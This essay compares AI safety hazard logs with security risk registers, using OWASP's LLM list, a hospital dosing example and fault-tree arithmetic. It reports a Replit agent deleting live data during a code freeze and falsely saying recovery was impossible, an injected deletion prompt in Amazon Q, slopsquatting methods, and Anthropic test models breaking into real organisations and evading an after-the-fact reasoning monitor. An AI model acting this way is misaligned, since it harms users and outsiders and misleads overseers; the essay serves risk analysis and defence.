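OWASP's explanation does not fit the figure for prompt injection well. An advisory records a flaw that somebody found, whether or not anyone has exploited it. More work on defence should therefore produce more advisories, at least for a while, because that work uncovers flaws. It could reduce the number of harmful attacks in an AI-harm database, but it is a poor explanation for a low count in vulnerability databases, which OWASP also used.

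The study also shows how much the counts depend on the sorting rule. Of the 18 prompt injection advisories, 10 also came under excessive agency and 10 under improper output handling, with 7 under both, so at least 13 had a second label. In one, an attacker's prompt influenced the input to a tool, the software failed to restrict that input, and it reached an interface that could execute commands. A classifier that had to choose one category could reasonably pick any of the three, and prompt injection might lose most of its count. This would explain the result without assuming anything about defences, but there is no proof that OWASP's classifiers worked this way.

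GitHub's advisory format makes such errors more likely because it has no field for whether a model was involved. Shifat and colleagues cite a flaw in the spacy-llm package. The flaw's CWE label is code injection, which is correct but does not show that the attack works through prompt templates. A classifier that relied on these labels could easily mistake an attack through a prompt for an ordinary software bug. The researchers found no new, LLM-specific kind of weakness among the advisories, which mostly involved familiar programming flaws.

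### What counts as an incident

The GitHub sample contained no advisories about misinformation, and this is unlikely to be due to chance. If even 7 of the 260 advisories had been about misinformation, a random sample of 100 would have missed them all only about 3% of the time. Shifat and colleagues warn that the sample may contain none because of limits in what people report, rather than because the risk doesn't exist.

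That warning is almost certainly right, because an advisory has to name a package and the affected versions. When a model invents a dose, there may be no faulty version to name and no patch that would make the model reliable. A database of AI harm can start from the person harmed, so it could include the Air Canada case without anyone knowing which software the airline used. Most of OWASP's misinformation cases therefore probably came from the AI-harm database, and OWASP could confirm this by publishing separate counts for each source.

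Both kinds of database can miss much of a case like that of the hospital assistant in the earlier examples. Its permission to submit orders is a setting in one hospital, so it wouldn't normally lead to a public advisory. If the assistant misreads a weight and the pharmacist catches the wrong dose, there is no harm to report either. The case might reach an AI-harm database if a patient were injured and someone made it public. Even then, the report might describe only a dosing error by an AI system and not mention the permission that let the order go through.

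The mix of sources could also change the ranking. Suppose that 60% of the harm reports and none of the vulnerability records concerned misinformation. Misinformation would then make up about 9% of the 6,639 records if 1,000 of them were harm reports, and about 27% if 3,000 were. The entry could move several places even if models' accuracy stayed the same.

New reporting rules may skew incident records towards attacks. Constantin reports that since 11 September 2026 the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has given manufacturers 24 hours to warn their national response team of an actively exploited vulnerability. The duty covers products but not how a customer deploys an agent, so it would not cover the hospital's permission or the misread weight. If these reports end up in public databases, attacks on products will be better documented than accidents, regardless of which is more common.

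OWASP says on its publication page that the research draws on thousands of "real-world AI security incidents". But the corpus includes a database of AI harm, and an AI system can harm someone without a security breach. If OWASP counts every record as a security incident, the number of misinformation cases can't show that misinformation is a security risk. It does show that false output is a common cause of recorded harm, which is useful for a safety team to know.

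The evidence for treating excessive agency as a security risk is stronger. Half of the 20 advisories under that entry also involved prompt injection, and the most common weaknesses were forms of command injection, in which an attacker gets a system to run commands of their choice. These are clearly security problems. But people publish advisories to warn of flaws that an attacker could exploit, so a safety team couldn't use these 20 to estimate how often an assistant with too many permissions does damage by mistake.

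### Do these entries belong on a security list?

Hardly any of the commentators on the 2026 edition object to including these entries. Larry Maccherone, who thinks that restricting agents makes them less secure, is sceptical about the rank of excessive agency, but neither he nor anyone else quoted by ReversingLabs asks for its removal. NIST's taxonomy of attacks and MITRE ATLAS are narrower in scope and cover only what attackers do. Neither is a criticism of OWASP, but there is a serious argument for limiting a security list in the same way.

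One argument against treating misinformation as a security risk is that it may make the wrong team responsible. A security team knows how to filter input, restrict accounts and investigate intruders, but it has no special ability to judge whether a dose is right for a child with kidney disease. If the security register assigns misinformation to the head of IT security, the chief pharmacist may assume that someone is dealing with it, while the security team leaves the medical errors alone. An entry that is mainly about accuracy may also take the place of another kind of attack in a list of ten.

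Supporters of the entries can answer that listing a risk doesn't determine who owns it. NIST's register includes an owner for each risk, and the hospital could name the chief pharmacist there. Eric adds that OWASP treats misinformation as a failure of the whole system rather than user carelessness, which gives the system's builders and operators less excuse to blame a tired clinician. Mend.io also advises against having the model's vendor check its output, because a checker built on the same model family would have the same blind spots. Mend.io sells independent checks, but a hospital that planned to have one LLM review another's drafts should still take the point seriously.

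One reason to include the entries is that attackers exploit the same failures, as the GitHub advisories show for excessive agency. Another is that the same controls can protect against both attacks and mistakes. Wilson's recommendations for excessive agency, which include making requests under the user's own limited identity, would limit the damage from either. For misinformation, Citadelo reports that OWASP now recommends separating generating a claim from acting on it, and verifying the claim in between. In the hospital, such a check could catch a wrong dose whether it came from a doctored letter or a misread weight.

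Someone who wanted a narrower list could reply that a shared control doesn't require a shared entry. A locked medicine cupboard prevents both theft and mix-ups, but a hospital can still record the two separately. The controls also overlap less for misinformation than for excessive agency. Eric compared the recommended measures for all ten entries and found that six, including excessive agency but not misinformation, relied mainly on least privilege (giving a component only the access it needs), authorisation outside the model, and checks at the point where other software or a person uses the output. A false summary can do harm without any special permission or tool call if someone believes it. The remedies are fact-checking and better interface design, and a security team may have little experience of either.

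The narrower list would put deliberately induced falsehoods under prompt injection or poisoning and leave the rest to safety engineers. This is hard to apply in practice because nobody knows at first whether a falsehood was induced deliberately. When a pharmacist finds a wrong dose, someone has to examine the referral letter, the patient's record and the model's output before ruling out an attack. If the security and safety teams each handle only their own kind of case, each may wait for the other to start. A shared entry at least gives both teams a reason to investigate.

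Excessive agency belongs on a security list on either view, since attackers can exploit an unneeded permission, and the advisories contain examples of this. For misinformation, it would help to know how often attackers cause the false output. Incident databases could add a field for whether an attacker was involved, with "unknown" as an option, and OWASP could then count accidents and attacks separately within each entry.

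## How does one cause end up in both logs?

Duplicates arise because careful safety and security teams often find the same design flaw by different methods, and each records it in its own words. A safety team starts with a harm and works back to its possible causes, while a security team usually starts with a catalogue and asks which entries apply to the system.

### Backwards from harm, forwards from a catalogue

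At the hospital, the safety team begins with a patient who has received a wrong dose. Just before that, an active medication order must have contained the wrong dose, so the team records this as the hazard. The team asks how a wrong dose could get into an order. Someone remembers a trial in which the assistant drafted a dose that appeared nowhere in the patient's record, and the team writes that down as a cause. A pharmacist should catch such errors, so the team also considers how the pharmacist's review could fail. It stops when each cause is specific enough for someone to act on.

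The security team checks the assistant against each entry in the OWASP list. Prompt injection applies because the assistant reads letters from outside the hospital. Excessive agency applies because its account can submit orders, which is more access than it needs. Misinformation applies because it could state something false that a clinician acts on. Each entry that applies becomes a row in the team's log, probably under OWASP's own heading, and the team adds a scenario to suit the hospital.

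Neither procedure requires anyone to check the other team's record. The UK Ministry of Defence's hazard log process does include a cross-check. After a project has recorded the safeguards for a hazard and assigned their owners, it looks for previously identified hazards or accident sequences linked to the new one. This should reveal two overlapping hazards in the same log, but a team could do the check properly and still miss a related row in a security register, because that row is neither a hazard nor an accident sequence.

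Searching for shared words may not help much either, because the safety team writes about doses, orders and pharmacists, while the security team writes about output, permissions and untrusted content. The entries also differ in scope. A single misinformation row in the security log may cover every false statement the assistant could make, including wrong allergies and garbled discharge summaries, and so overlap with causes of several hazards. The matching cause in the hazard log may cover only doses.

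A register can acquire duplicates even if the safety team adds nothing to it. A register that the security team built from OWASP's 2023 list has a row for overreliance. When the team updates the register to a later edition, they may add a row for misinformation and keep the old one, because the titles look like different risks.

Duplicates are easiest to deal with early. The Ministry warns that hazards poorly defined when they enter the log can be very difficult to reorganise later, because the log needs a clear audit trail.

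### The hospital's two records

Suppose the safety team's log contains one hazard with two causes:

| Reference | Type | Description |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | Hazard | Wrong dose in an active medication order |
| C1 | Cause | The model states a dose that is not in the patient's record |
| C2 | Cause | The pharmacist approves the order without checking it |

The security team's register has three rows:

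| Reference | OWASP entry | Description |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Misinformation | The assistant invents a dose and presents it as correct |
| R2 | Excessive agency | The assistant can submit orders, though it should only draft them |
| R3 | Prompt injection | Hidden text in a referral letter makes the assistant change the dose |

R1 repeats C1. Both describe the same model making the same mistake about the same drug, so R1 adds at most another rating and another owner.

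R2 describes a permission rather than an event. This permission lets both C1 and R3 produce an active order. The safety team could easily have missed it when working from the specification, which describes an assistant that only drafts. The security team found it by checking what the account could actually do.

R3 is another cause of H1, but the hazard log doesn't list it. The safety team asked how the assistant might go wrong but didn't ask whether someone might make it go wrong deliberately. The wording of C1 makes this gap hard to see, because a tampered dose sounds like another dose "not in the patient's record". But if the hospital files the referral letter in the record, the tampered dose is in the record. Software that compared each draft with everything on file would then catch the invented dose but miss the tampered one. To catch both, it would need to compare the draft with a source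 that the letter's author can't change, such as the hospital's own dosing limits for the patient's weight.

The register has no row for the pharmacist who approves without checking. R1 covers this at most by implication, because OWASP merged overreliance into misinformation.

C2 is also slightly out of place in the hazard log. The pharmacist reviews orders that are already active, so strictly C2 belongs in the accident sequence, as the failure of a safeguard. Teams can easily misfile an entry like this, which makes matching harder because one record might list the problem under causes and the other under controls.

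Adding up the ratings of all the entries in the two records would give a misleading total. But if someone deleted the register's rows as repeats because both records were about wrong doses, they would lose the record of the attack and the permission.

In England, a hospital would probably have more than two records to compare. The NHS standard DCB0129 requires manufacturers of health IT systems to keep a hazard log, and its companion, DCB0160, requires something similar of organisations that deploy them. If the manufacturer and the hospital each keep a security register as well, the invented dose could appear in four records.

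The real cases below show how such overlaps arise, but none includes a count of duplicates in a real pair of logs. A hospital could produce one with fairly little work by having two people independently review both logs and mark each pair of entries as the same event, a trigger and its enabling condition, or unrelated. They would then compare their answers, much as Shifat and colleagues did with the GitHub advisories.

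### Invented package names

Programmers build most software partly from packages, reusable pieces of code that they download by name from a public registry. The main registries are PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. An LLM that writes code sometimes gives instructions to install a package that doesn't exist. Without an attacker, this does little harm, because the installation fails with an error message and the programmer loses a few minutes.

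An attacker can make the same mistake far more serious. Churilov (2026) points out in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* that anyone with an email address can register an unused name for free, and that neither registry reviews first-time uploads. The attacker asks a popular model many programming questions, collects the made-up names in its answers, and publishes malicious code under one of them. The next programmer who gets the same suggestion installs that code and this time sees no error message.

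Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security documented attacks of this kind, usually called *slopsquatting*, in 2023. According to *Slopsquatting meets Dependency Confusion* (2025), a blog post by someone who helped coin the word, it came out of an April 2025 conversation about how a registry's records of failed lookups could reveal which invented names would be most valuable to an attacker.

The attack only works if models invent the same names repeatedly. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) tested this in *We Have a Package for You!*, as part of a study of 576,000 code samples from 16 models. They collected package names from install commands and by asking each model which packages its code needed. Of the 2.23 million names, 440,445 (19.7%) were missing from the registries, including 205,474 distinct names. Commercial models invented 5.2% of their package names on average, compared with 21.7%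 for open-source models.

The researchers then reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented name, ten times each. The same name came back in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. A large share of these errors are therefore predictable enough for someone to exploit, though a safety engineer might have treated them as random noise.

Those models are now old. Churilov put the same questions to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, and checked the package names in their 199,840 responses against the live registries. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of package mentions were of invented packages, about the same as for commercial models in 2024. The comparison is rough, because Churilov took names from install commands and import statements instead of asking the models for lists. The five models had 104 invented names in common, so an attacker who registered one of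 those could reach customers of several AI companies. Churilov estimates that collecting names on this scale costs about $1,160.

Attackers don't seem to have done this very often. Within about six months, someone had registered 25 of the 2,282 different invented names. One of these packages contained malware, two were empty, and Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22. Some owners may be researchers keeping the names away from attackers. But the models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously hosted malware, which the registries had since removed.

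Churilov's list of shared inventions was public by mistake for six months, with no detectable effect on registrations. None of 87 published names was registered, compared with 2 of 101 similar unpublished ones. The groups were small, so the comparison could only have detected an increase from about 1% to more than 10%.

An invented name can also spread without an attacker or a second hallucination. Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido describes a case in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*. In October 2025, somebody added 47 LLM-written instruction files for AI agents to a public code repository, apparently without reviewing them. At least two included an instruction to run a package called react-codeshift, whose name seems to blend two real ones, jscodeshift and react-codemod. Other people copied the files, and by January 2026 the name was in 237 repositories.

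Eriksen registered it on 14 January, before any attacker did, and published a harmless placeholder. The placeholder had about 74 downloads on the first day, most of them probably by automated scanners, and then one to four a day. Eriksen thinks the later downloads came from agents following the instructions. That is plausible, but download counts alone can't prove it.

A safety team at a software company might record this as "the build fails because the model names a package that doesn't exist" and give it a low severity. The security team could record the same error under misinformation, supply chain, or both. OWASP's 2025 page on misinformation describes the attack.

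These entries overlap, but keeping only the safety team's version would be a mistake. Its natural safeguard is to check whether the package exists before installing it. Spracklen and colleagues explain why this fails against an attacker, who may already have published a package under the invented name. The check therefore catches the error only while it is a nuisance, before it becomes dangerous. A better check would also cover who published the package, when, and whether anyone at the company has approved it.

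Sometimes an attacker chooses the package name before a model recommends it. A report in the AI Incident Database describes how Google's AI Overview, which answers search queries with generated text, recommended a malicious package called @async-mutex/mutex. An attacker had chosen that name to resemble a legitimate package, async-mutex. A register row that covers only names invented by a model would miss this case, though the programmer would experience both in the same way.

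### Agents that delete data

In July 2025, an AI agent made by the coding company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur who was trying it out. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and Lemkin had declared a code freeze, which should have ruled out any change to the live system.

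The agent then told Lemkin that the data could not be restored. This was false, and Lemkin recovered it by hand. Someone keeping a register based on OWASP's list could therefore file the incident under both excessive agency, for the deletion, and misinformation, for the wrong answer about recovery. They could also file it under overreliance, because Lemkin told Fortune that next time he would challenge such an answer instead of relying on it.

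The agent also said that it had "panicked". This is poor evidence of what caused the deletion, since a model can produce a fluent explanation of its behaviour that has little to do with the actual cause. A safety team would do better to record that the agent could write to the live database during a freeze, which the team can verify and change. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced remedies of this type: automatic separation of development and live databases, better ways to restore data, and a planning-only mode for the agent.

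In the same month, someone tried to cause a deletion on purpose through Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant that runs inside a popular code editor. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that a GitHub access token in the software's build system had broader permissions than it should have. The attacker used it to add malicious code to the assistant's public repository, and an automatic process included that code in the next release. According to AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025), the attacker wrote a prompt instructing the assistant to delete the user's local files and cloud resources, and presented this as cleaning up the system.

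An attacker got such an instruction into a released product, but AWS found that a syntax error had prevented the code from running. The case therefore doesn't show whether the assistant would have followed the instruction.

A company that used both products might log a single hazard, "live data can disappear with no recoverable copy". The Replit deletion would be an obvious cause. If the safety team had considered only ways an agent might go wrong by itself, the log could omit the doctored Amazon Q release, just as the hospital's log omits the doctored referral letter. The security register could list the Amazon Q case twice, under supply chain and under prompt injection, because the attacker used a compromised release to deliver a hostile prompt.

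Both cases involve too much access, but they aren't duplicates. At Replit, the agent could reach live data, while at Amazon, a token in the build system had excessive rights, which let the attacker in. Fixing one would not have fixed the other. If a security team titled both "excessive permissions", a later reviewer might merge them and leave one flaw without an owner.

In April 2026, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a startup, in nine seconds. It was running in the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, an error that should have stayed in a test environment reached live storage because the access token worked across environments. One API call to the hosting company, Railway, could erase a storage volume without confirmation, and the backups were on the same volume. PocketOS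 had to rebuild much of its data by hand. Crane, who spoke for PocketOS, blamed these arrangements more than the model's decision.

Railway's own account supports the part about the token. The company states in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) that the agent used a long-lived, account-wide token it had found on a developer's machine. People who deleted a volume through Railway's website already had 48 hours to change their minds, but deletions through its programming interface took effect at once. Abdelwahab notes in a longer post on the Railway blog that agents tend to use that interface, while the company had built many of its protections into the tools that people click through. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the programming interface.

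The delay helps no matter what caused the deletion, as long as someone notices in time, so both teams would have good reason to list it. If each team listed it under a different name, the company would still have only one delay.

Later cases had different triggers. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a coding agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the deletion to junctions, which are entries in one Windows folder that lead to another folder. A program that treats a junction as an ordinary folder can delete files outside the folder it was meant to clear. Programmers made this mistake long before LLMs existed, so a software company may well already have it in an old hazard log, with no mention of AI. A new row for excessive agency would then duplicate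 an entry that nobody on the AI project has read.

Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes another case where an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished season. "Production" in a log entry's title could mean a live computer system or the making of a television programme, so two teams at a broadcaster might easily read it differently.

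The table shows how the three database and assistant cases might appear in the two kinds of record if the safety team has already added the deliberate cause.

| Case | Cause in the hazard log | Rows in the security register |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | The agent can change live data during a freeze | Excessive agency; misinformation, for the false answer about recovery |
| Amazon Q | A tampered release instructs the assistant to delete resources | Supply chain; prompt injection |
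| PocketOS | The agent can use a token that is valid for live storage, where the backups are too | Excessive agency |

### Tests that reached real systems

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents that are harder to classify as accident or attack. Its Claude models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve secret text. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that the exercise was a simulation without internet access. But they did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises. The models broke into the systems of real organisations.

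Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes an exercise in which the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four separate runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another exercise, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

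In the third incident, Claude Mythos 5 found setup instructions that told the fictional company's developers to install a Python package nobody had ever published. It registered the name on PyPI and uploaded malicious code, expecting the fictional company's machines to install it. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One was a security company's malware scanner, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems. The method was much the same as slopsquatting, except that whoever wrote the instructions had supplied the name and an AI model exploited it.

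At first, Anthropic judged the incidents to be "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where a harness is the software that runs a model during a test. On this reading, the models did what the exercise asked and had been misinformed about where they were. The main entry in a log would therefore be the open internet connection.

In September, Anthropic revised this diagnosis and added a fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It now identified two problems in the models themselves: *biased reasoning*, a tendency to disregard or misread evidence that the internet was real, and *recklessness*, a willingness to take harmful actions to finish the task. Anthropic also conceded that it had relied too much on the models' own statements about what they believed.

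The new diagnosis rests partly on experiments in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and edited the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the environment was not a simulation had little effect on what the model did, although it more often acknowledged that real harm was possible. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7, by contrast, went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. These results are stronger evidence than the models' stated reasons because they show what changed the models' actions. However, they come from Anthropic, which made both models. Anthropic has arranged for METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate too.

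The two diagnoses are compatible. Anthropic still believes that the incidents wouldn't have happened if the test environments had been isolated. The open connection made the break-ins possible, and the biased reasoning was part of what led the models to use it. But a company that logged the July and September diagnoses as separate causes, without linking them, would have two entries for the same break-ins, each of which looked like a complete explanation. If it instead replaced the July diagnosis with the September one, it might forget to check its network settings.

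The incidents also show that whether an event counts as an accident or an attack can depend on who is recording it. For Anthropic and Irregular, a test went wrong and hurt outsiders, which belongs in a hazard log. The security company whose scanner ran the package faced an intruder who planted malware, stole credentials and used them. It could properly record an attack, and it would need the same defences if a criminal had done it. Yet no person wanted that company to suffer a loss. A register with a field for the attacker's motive would need an option for an AI model that deliberately carries out an attack because it has misjudged, or disregarded, where it is.

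Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught this kind of behaviour. Another set of monitors, which review a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. If a safety team listed biased reasoning as a cause and a security team listed these monitors as a control, neither record would show that the cause could make the control fail.

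## What does counting a cause twice do to the risk estimate?

Counting a cause twice makes the risk estimate too high, while counting a safeguard twice makes it too low, often by a much larger factor. Engineers who analyse nuclear plants and spacecraft have dealt with this problem for decades, and most of it can be solved with simple algebra.

### One event, two names

A *fault tree* is a diagram that starts from an unwanted event, such as harm to a patient, and works down to the failures that would bring it about. Below an OR gate in the diagram, any one of the failures is enough. Below an AND gate, all of them must happen. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fault Tree Handbook*, by Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981), turns such a tree into equations, with a plus sign for "or" and a dot for "and". Two of the rules deal with repetition:

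- A + A = A
- A · A = A

"The model invents a dose or the model invents a dose" means the same as "the model invents a dose", and so does the version with "and". If that event has a probability of 0.1, adding the probability to itself gives 0.2 and multiplying it by itself gives 0.01, but the correct answer in both cases is 0.1. Analysts therefore simplify the events before putting in the probabilities.

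One of the handbook's practice trees shows how much it matters to simplify the equation before putting in probabilities. Its equation is (A + B + C) · (C + A · B), which simplifies to C + A · B. Vesely and colleagues apply the result to a water supply with two pumps, A and B, and one valve, C. The water stops if the valve fails closed or both pumps fail. If each part had, for illustration, a 1% chance of failing, the simplified equation would give a probability of about 0.0101. The original equation would give 0.03 × 0.0101, or about 0.0003, which is more than thirty times too low. C appears in both brackets, so the arithmetic treats one stuck valve as two separate failures that have to coincide.

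The algebra only helps if the analyst can see that two entries are the same event. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) warns that if one component failure has two names, the calculation will treat it as a double failure under an AND gate and count it twice under an OR gate. NASA advises agreeing on names before building the tree, because renaming events afterwards is difficult and likely to introduce errors. When one human error can disable several components, analysts should give it the same identifier everywhere it appears. If two teams write a hazard log and a security register separately, they have no such convention, so the hospital's invented dose is C1 in one and R1 in the other, and no software will match the two entries.

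Other entries overlap without being identical. An entry for invented doses already includes invented doses for children, so a separate entry for children adds nothing to the total. If two entries overlap only in part, the probability of at least one is the sum of the two probabilities minus the probability of both. Analysts often skip the subtraction. The resulting estimate is never too low, and it is quite accurate for independent events with probabilities below about 0.1. But two entries that name the same event are completely dependent, so adding their probabilities gives twice the correct figure.

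### The hospital's numbers

The figures in this example are hypothetical. Suppose an invented dose appears in the hospital's active orders 0.3 times a year, and a dose injected through a doctored letter appears 0.1 times a year. The pharmacist misses one in ten of each kind, and every missed error harms a patient. The harm rate is (0.3 + 0.1) × 0.1 = 0.04 a year, or one patient every 25 years.

If an analyst combines the two records and counts the invented dose twice, once as a cause from the hazard log and once as misinformation from the security register, the estimate rises to 0.07. The higher estimate is more cautious, but it also distorts priorities. Invented doses now account for 86% of the estimated harm instead of 75%, so the hospital might spend money on the model's accuracy that it should have spent on checking letters.

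The pharmacist can also appear twice. The hazard log might list "human oversight" as a safeguard while the register lists "human-in-the-loop approval", when both mean the same pharmacist checking the order once. An analyst who took these for two checks, each missing one error in ten, would multiply by 0.1 twice and get 0.004 a year, a tenth of the correct figure. The second factor should be 1, because the "second" check misses every error that the first one misses.

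| What the analyst counts | Calculation | Harm per year | One patient every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything once | (0.3 + 0.1) × 0.1 | 0.04 | 25 years |
| Invented dose twice | (0.3 + 0.3 + 0.1) × 0.1 | 0.07 | 14 years |
| Pharmacist twice | (0.3 + 0.1) × 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.004 | 250 years |
| Both twice | (0.3 + 0.3 + 0.1) × 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.007 | 143 years |

With both errors, the estimate is still almost six times too low. Duplicating a cause adds its rate again, but duplicating a safeguard multiplies the whole estimate by the safeguard's miss rate. The analyst would have to list the invented dose thirteen times to make up for counting the pharmacist's review twice. The error is larger when the safeguard is better. If the pharmacist missed only one wrong dose in a hundred, counting the review twice would make the estimate a hundred times too low.

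### Are two safeguards really two?

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA), a method from the chemical industry, has a rule against counting a cause twice. The analyst starts with how often an initiating event occurs, such as the failure of a gauge on a fuel tank, then multiplies that rate by each protection layer's probability of failure and compares the result with a target. The multiplication is only valid if the layers fail independently. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), in its glossary entry *Independent Protection Layer (IPL)*, therefore requires that no layer can be impaired by the initiating event or by another layer.

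Even professional risk analysts count the same thing twice. In December 2005 a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield fuel depot in England and the vapour exploded. Operators of similar sites later sent layers of protection analysis (LOPA) studies of their own tanks to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British safety regulator. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined 15 of these studies, most of them by consultants. Many did not show that their protection layers were independent, and often the same level sensor or controller seemed to serve more than one layer. One study counted the tank gauge both as a cause of overfilling and as a protection against it. Some studies counted low staffing twice, first to argue that nobody was likely to be near an explosion and again to argue that an explosion was unlikely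 to kill anyone.

*A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls* (Chambers and Pearson, 2011) describes a later study in which a second operator confirmed the first one's reading of the fuel level. The study gave each operator an error probability of 0.001 and multiplied the two to get one in a million. HSE's human factors experts regard 0.001 as very low even for one operator. Two people working together at the same site are also likely to make related mistakes, and the industry's guidance warns that a second check may reduce the error rate only slightly or not at all.

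The hospital would face the same question if it added a second pharmacist. If the two worked independently and each missed one error in ten, the harm rate would be 0.004 a year. But suppose the second pharmacist sees the first one's signature, relaxes, and misses half of the errors the first one missed. The rate is then 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.02 a year. LOPA in its basic form would give this second check no credit and leave the estimate at 0.04. A 2016 article, *Dependent, independent, and pseudo-independent protection layers in risk analysis*, calls that treatment pessimistic but accepts that assuming independence may be too optimistic. The hospital could measure how much the second check helps by counting how many of the first pharmacist's misses the second one catches.

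HSE is stricter. According to *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis* (Chambers, 2016), it gives no credit for an operator who relies on the ordinary control system's sensor, works the same valve as another layer, or has other demands on their time. Taken literally, the last condition would rule out almost every hospital pharmacist. HSE also expects a layer to detect the problem, decide what to do and do it. A dose warning on the pharmacist's screen would not count as a separate layer, because it stops nothing until the pharmacist reads it and acts. Software that refuses orders for any dose above a limit could count.

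Even that software might fail for the same reason the assistant does. If a nurse has entered the wrong weight in the patient's record, the assistant will draft a wrong dose, and software that calculates its limit from the same record will let the order through. AIChE's *Common Cause Failure* covers this case, in which one cause both produces the initiating event and defeats the safeguard.

A team can also credit a safeguard twice when it appears only once in the records. Chambers and Pearson note that past error rates already reflect the protections in place at the time. Suppose the hospital had taken its figure of 0.3 invented doses a year from reports by nurses, who see an order only after the pharmacist has approved it. The pharmacist would already have removed most of the errors from that count, so multiplying by 0.1 would credit the review a second time. Searching the two records for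 duplicates would not reveal this, so someone has to ask where each number came from.

### The cost of merging too much

A hospital trying to remove duplicates may also merge causes that need separate entries. Suppose the person who alters the referral letter also adds a believable reason for the high dose, such as a poor response to the usual one. The pharmacist still misses one in ten invented doses but now misses half of the injected ones. The harm rate is 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.03 + 0.05 = 0.08 a year. If the log combined both causes as "wrong dose from the assistant", with a single miss rate of one in ten, the estimate would stay at 0.04, half the true figure.

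The checks are also not independent here, because the letter that causes the wrong order also makes the pharmacist less likely to notice it. The pharmacist's review is therefore a sound check against invented doses but a weaker one against injected doses.

The hospital could get the right total from a pooled entry if it tested its pharmacists on a realistic mix of errors. They would miss 20% on average, and 0.4 × 0.2 is 0.08. But the entry would still be a poor guide to what to do next. If the hospital stopped the assistant from reading outside letters, it would predict from the pooled figures that the rate would fall to 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The actual rate would fall to 0.03, because injected doses cause more than 60% of the harm in this example, even though they are only a quarter of the wrong orders.

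The *Fault Tree Handbook* analyzes a circuit that should switch off three motors after a minute. Two of the events are worded almost identically. In both, the same relay's contacts fail to open when another relay has stayed closed too long, and only the other relay differs. Vesely and colleagues warn against treating them as one event, because the first needs only a single timer to fail, while the second needs all three to fail. An analyst who reused the second analysis for the first would overlook a pair of failures that can leave a motor running.

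The hospital can therefore put two causes on one line of the calculation only if the same safeguards work equally well against both. Causes that are worded similarly, or even produce the same wrong order, may still need separate lines.

### Ratings, owners and closed entries

Duplicate entries can also give the same hazard two different ratings. The safety team may rate the invented dose "high" because a patient could die, while the security team rates it "medium" because it is thinking of a lawsuit. Managers can then cite whichever rating suits them, the lower one to postpone the work or the higher one to get a bigger budget.

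If each copy has its own owner, the two owners may fix the same problem separately, perhaps in incompatible ways, or each may leave it to the other. When a hazard turns out to belong to another project, the UK Ministry of Defence has the team that found it inform the person with authority over that project and record in its own log that it has done so. Without that record, anyone reading the log could only guess that the other team had been told.

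Duplicate entries can also end up with different statuses. The Ministry advises keeping a hazard open until someone has confirmed that every agreed action is complete, and closing irrelevant entries with a reason, never deleting them. Suppose the hospital's security team closes the misinformation row in its register because the vendor has released a more accurate model. The safety team keeps its entry open because nobody has yet written the new procedure for reviewing orders. Anyone who reads only the register will conclude that invented doses are no longer a problem.

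Duplicate entries for a safeguard become inconsistent in the same way, and this also distorts the risk estimate. If the hospital cuts its pharmacists' hours at night, the safety team may record that "human oversight" has become weaker, while the register still lists "human-in-the-loop approval" at full strength. Planned safeguards can cause a similar error. The Ministry expects reports from the log to distinguish controls already in place from those under consideration. If the security team copies a planned dose limit into its register without that distinction, it will count a reduction in risk from software that doesn't exist yet.

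### Registers that use scores

Many security teams' registers contain no annual rates, only scores from 1 to 5 or labels such as "high" and "low". They have good reason to avoid rates. In *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, Gutfraind and Bier (2025) explain that a full probabilistic analysis requires a list of every possible adverse event, with a frequency and a consequence for each. The total risk is found by multiplying each event's frequency by its consequence and adding the results. Gutfraind and Bier consider this impractical for systems built on LLMs, especially against adversaries who adapt, and prefer qualitative strategies such as layered defences and fail-safe design. They expect probabilities to become more useful as data accumulate.

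The injected doses in the hospital example are hard to describe with an annual rate, because a rate of 0.1 a year suggests something like a component that wears out, but an attacker whose first letter works may send ten more the following week.

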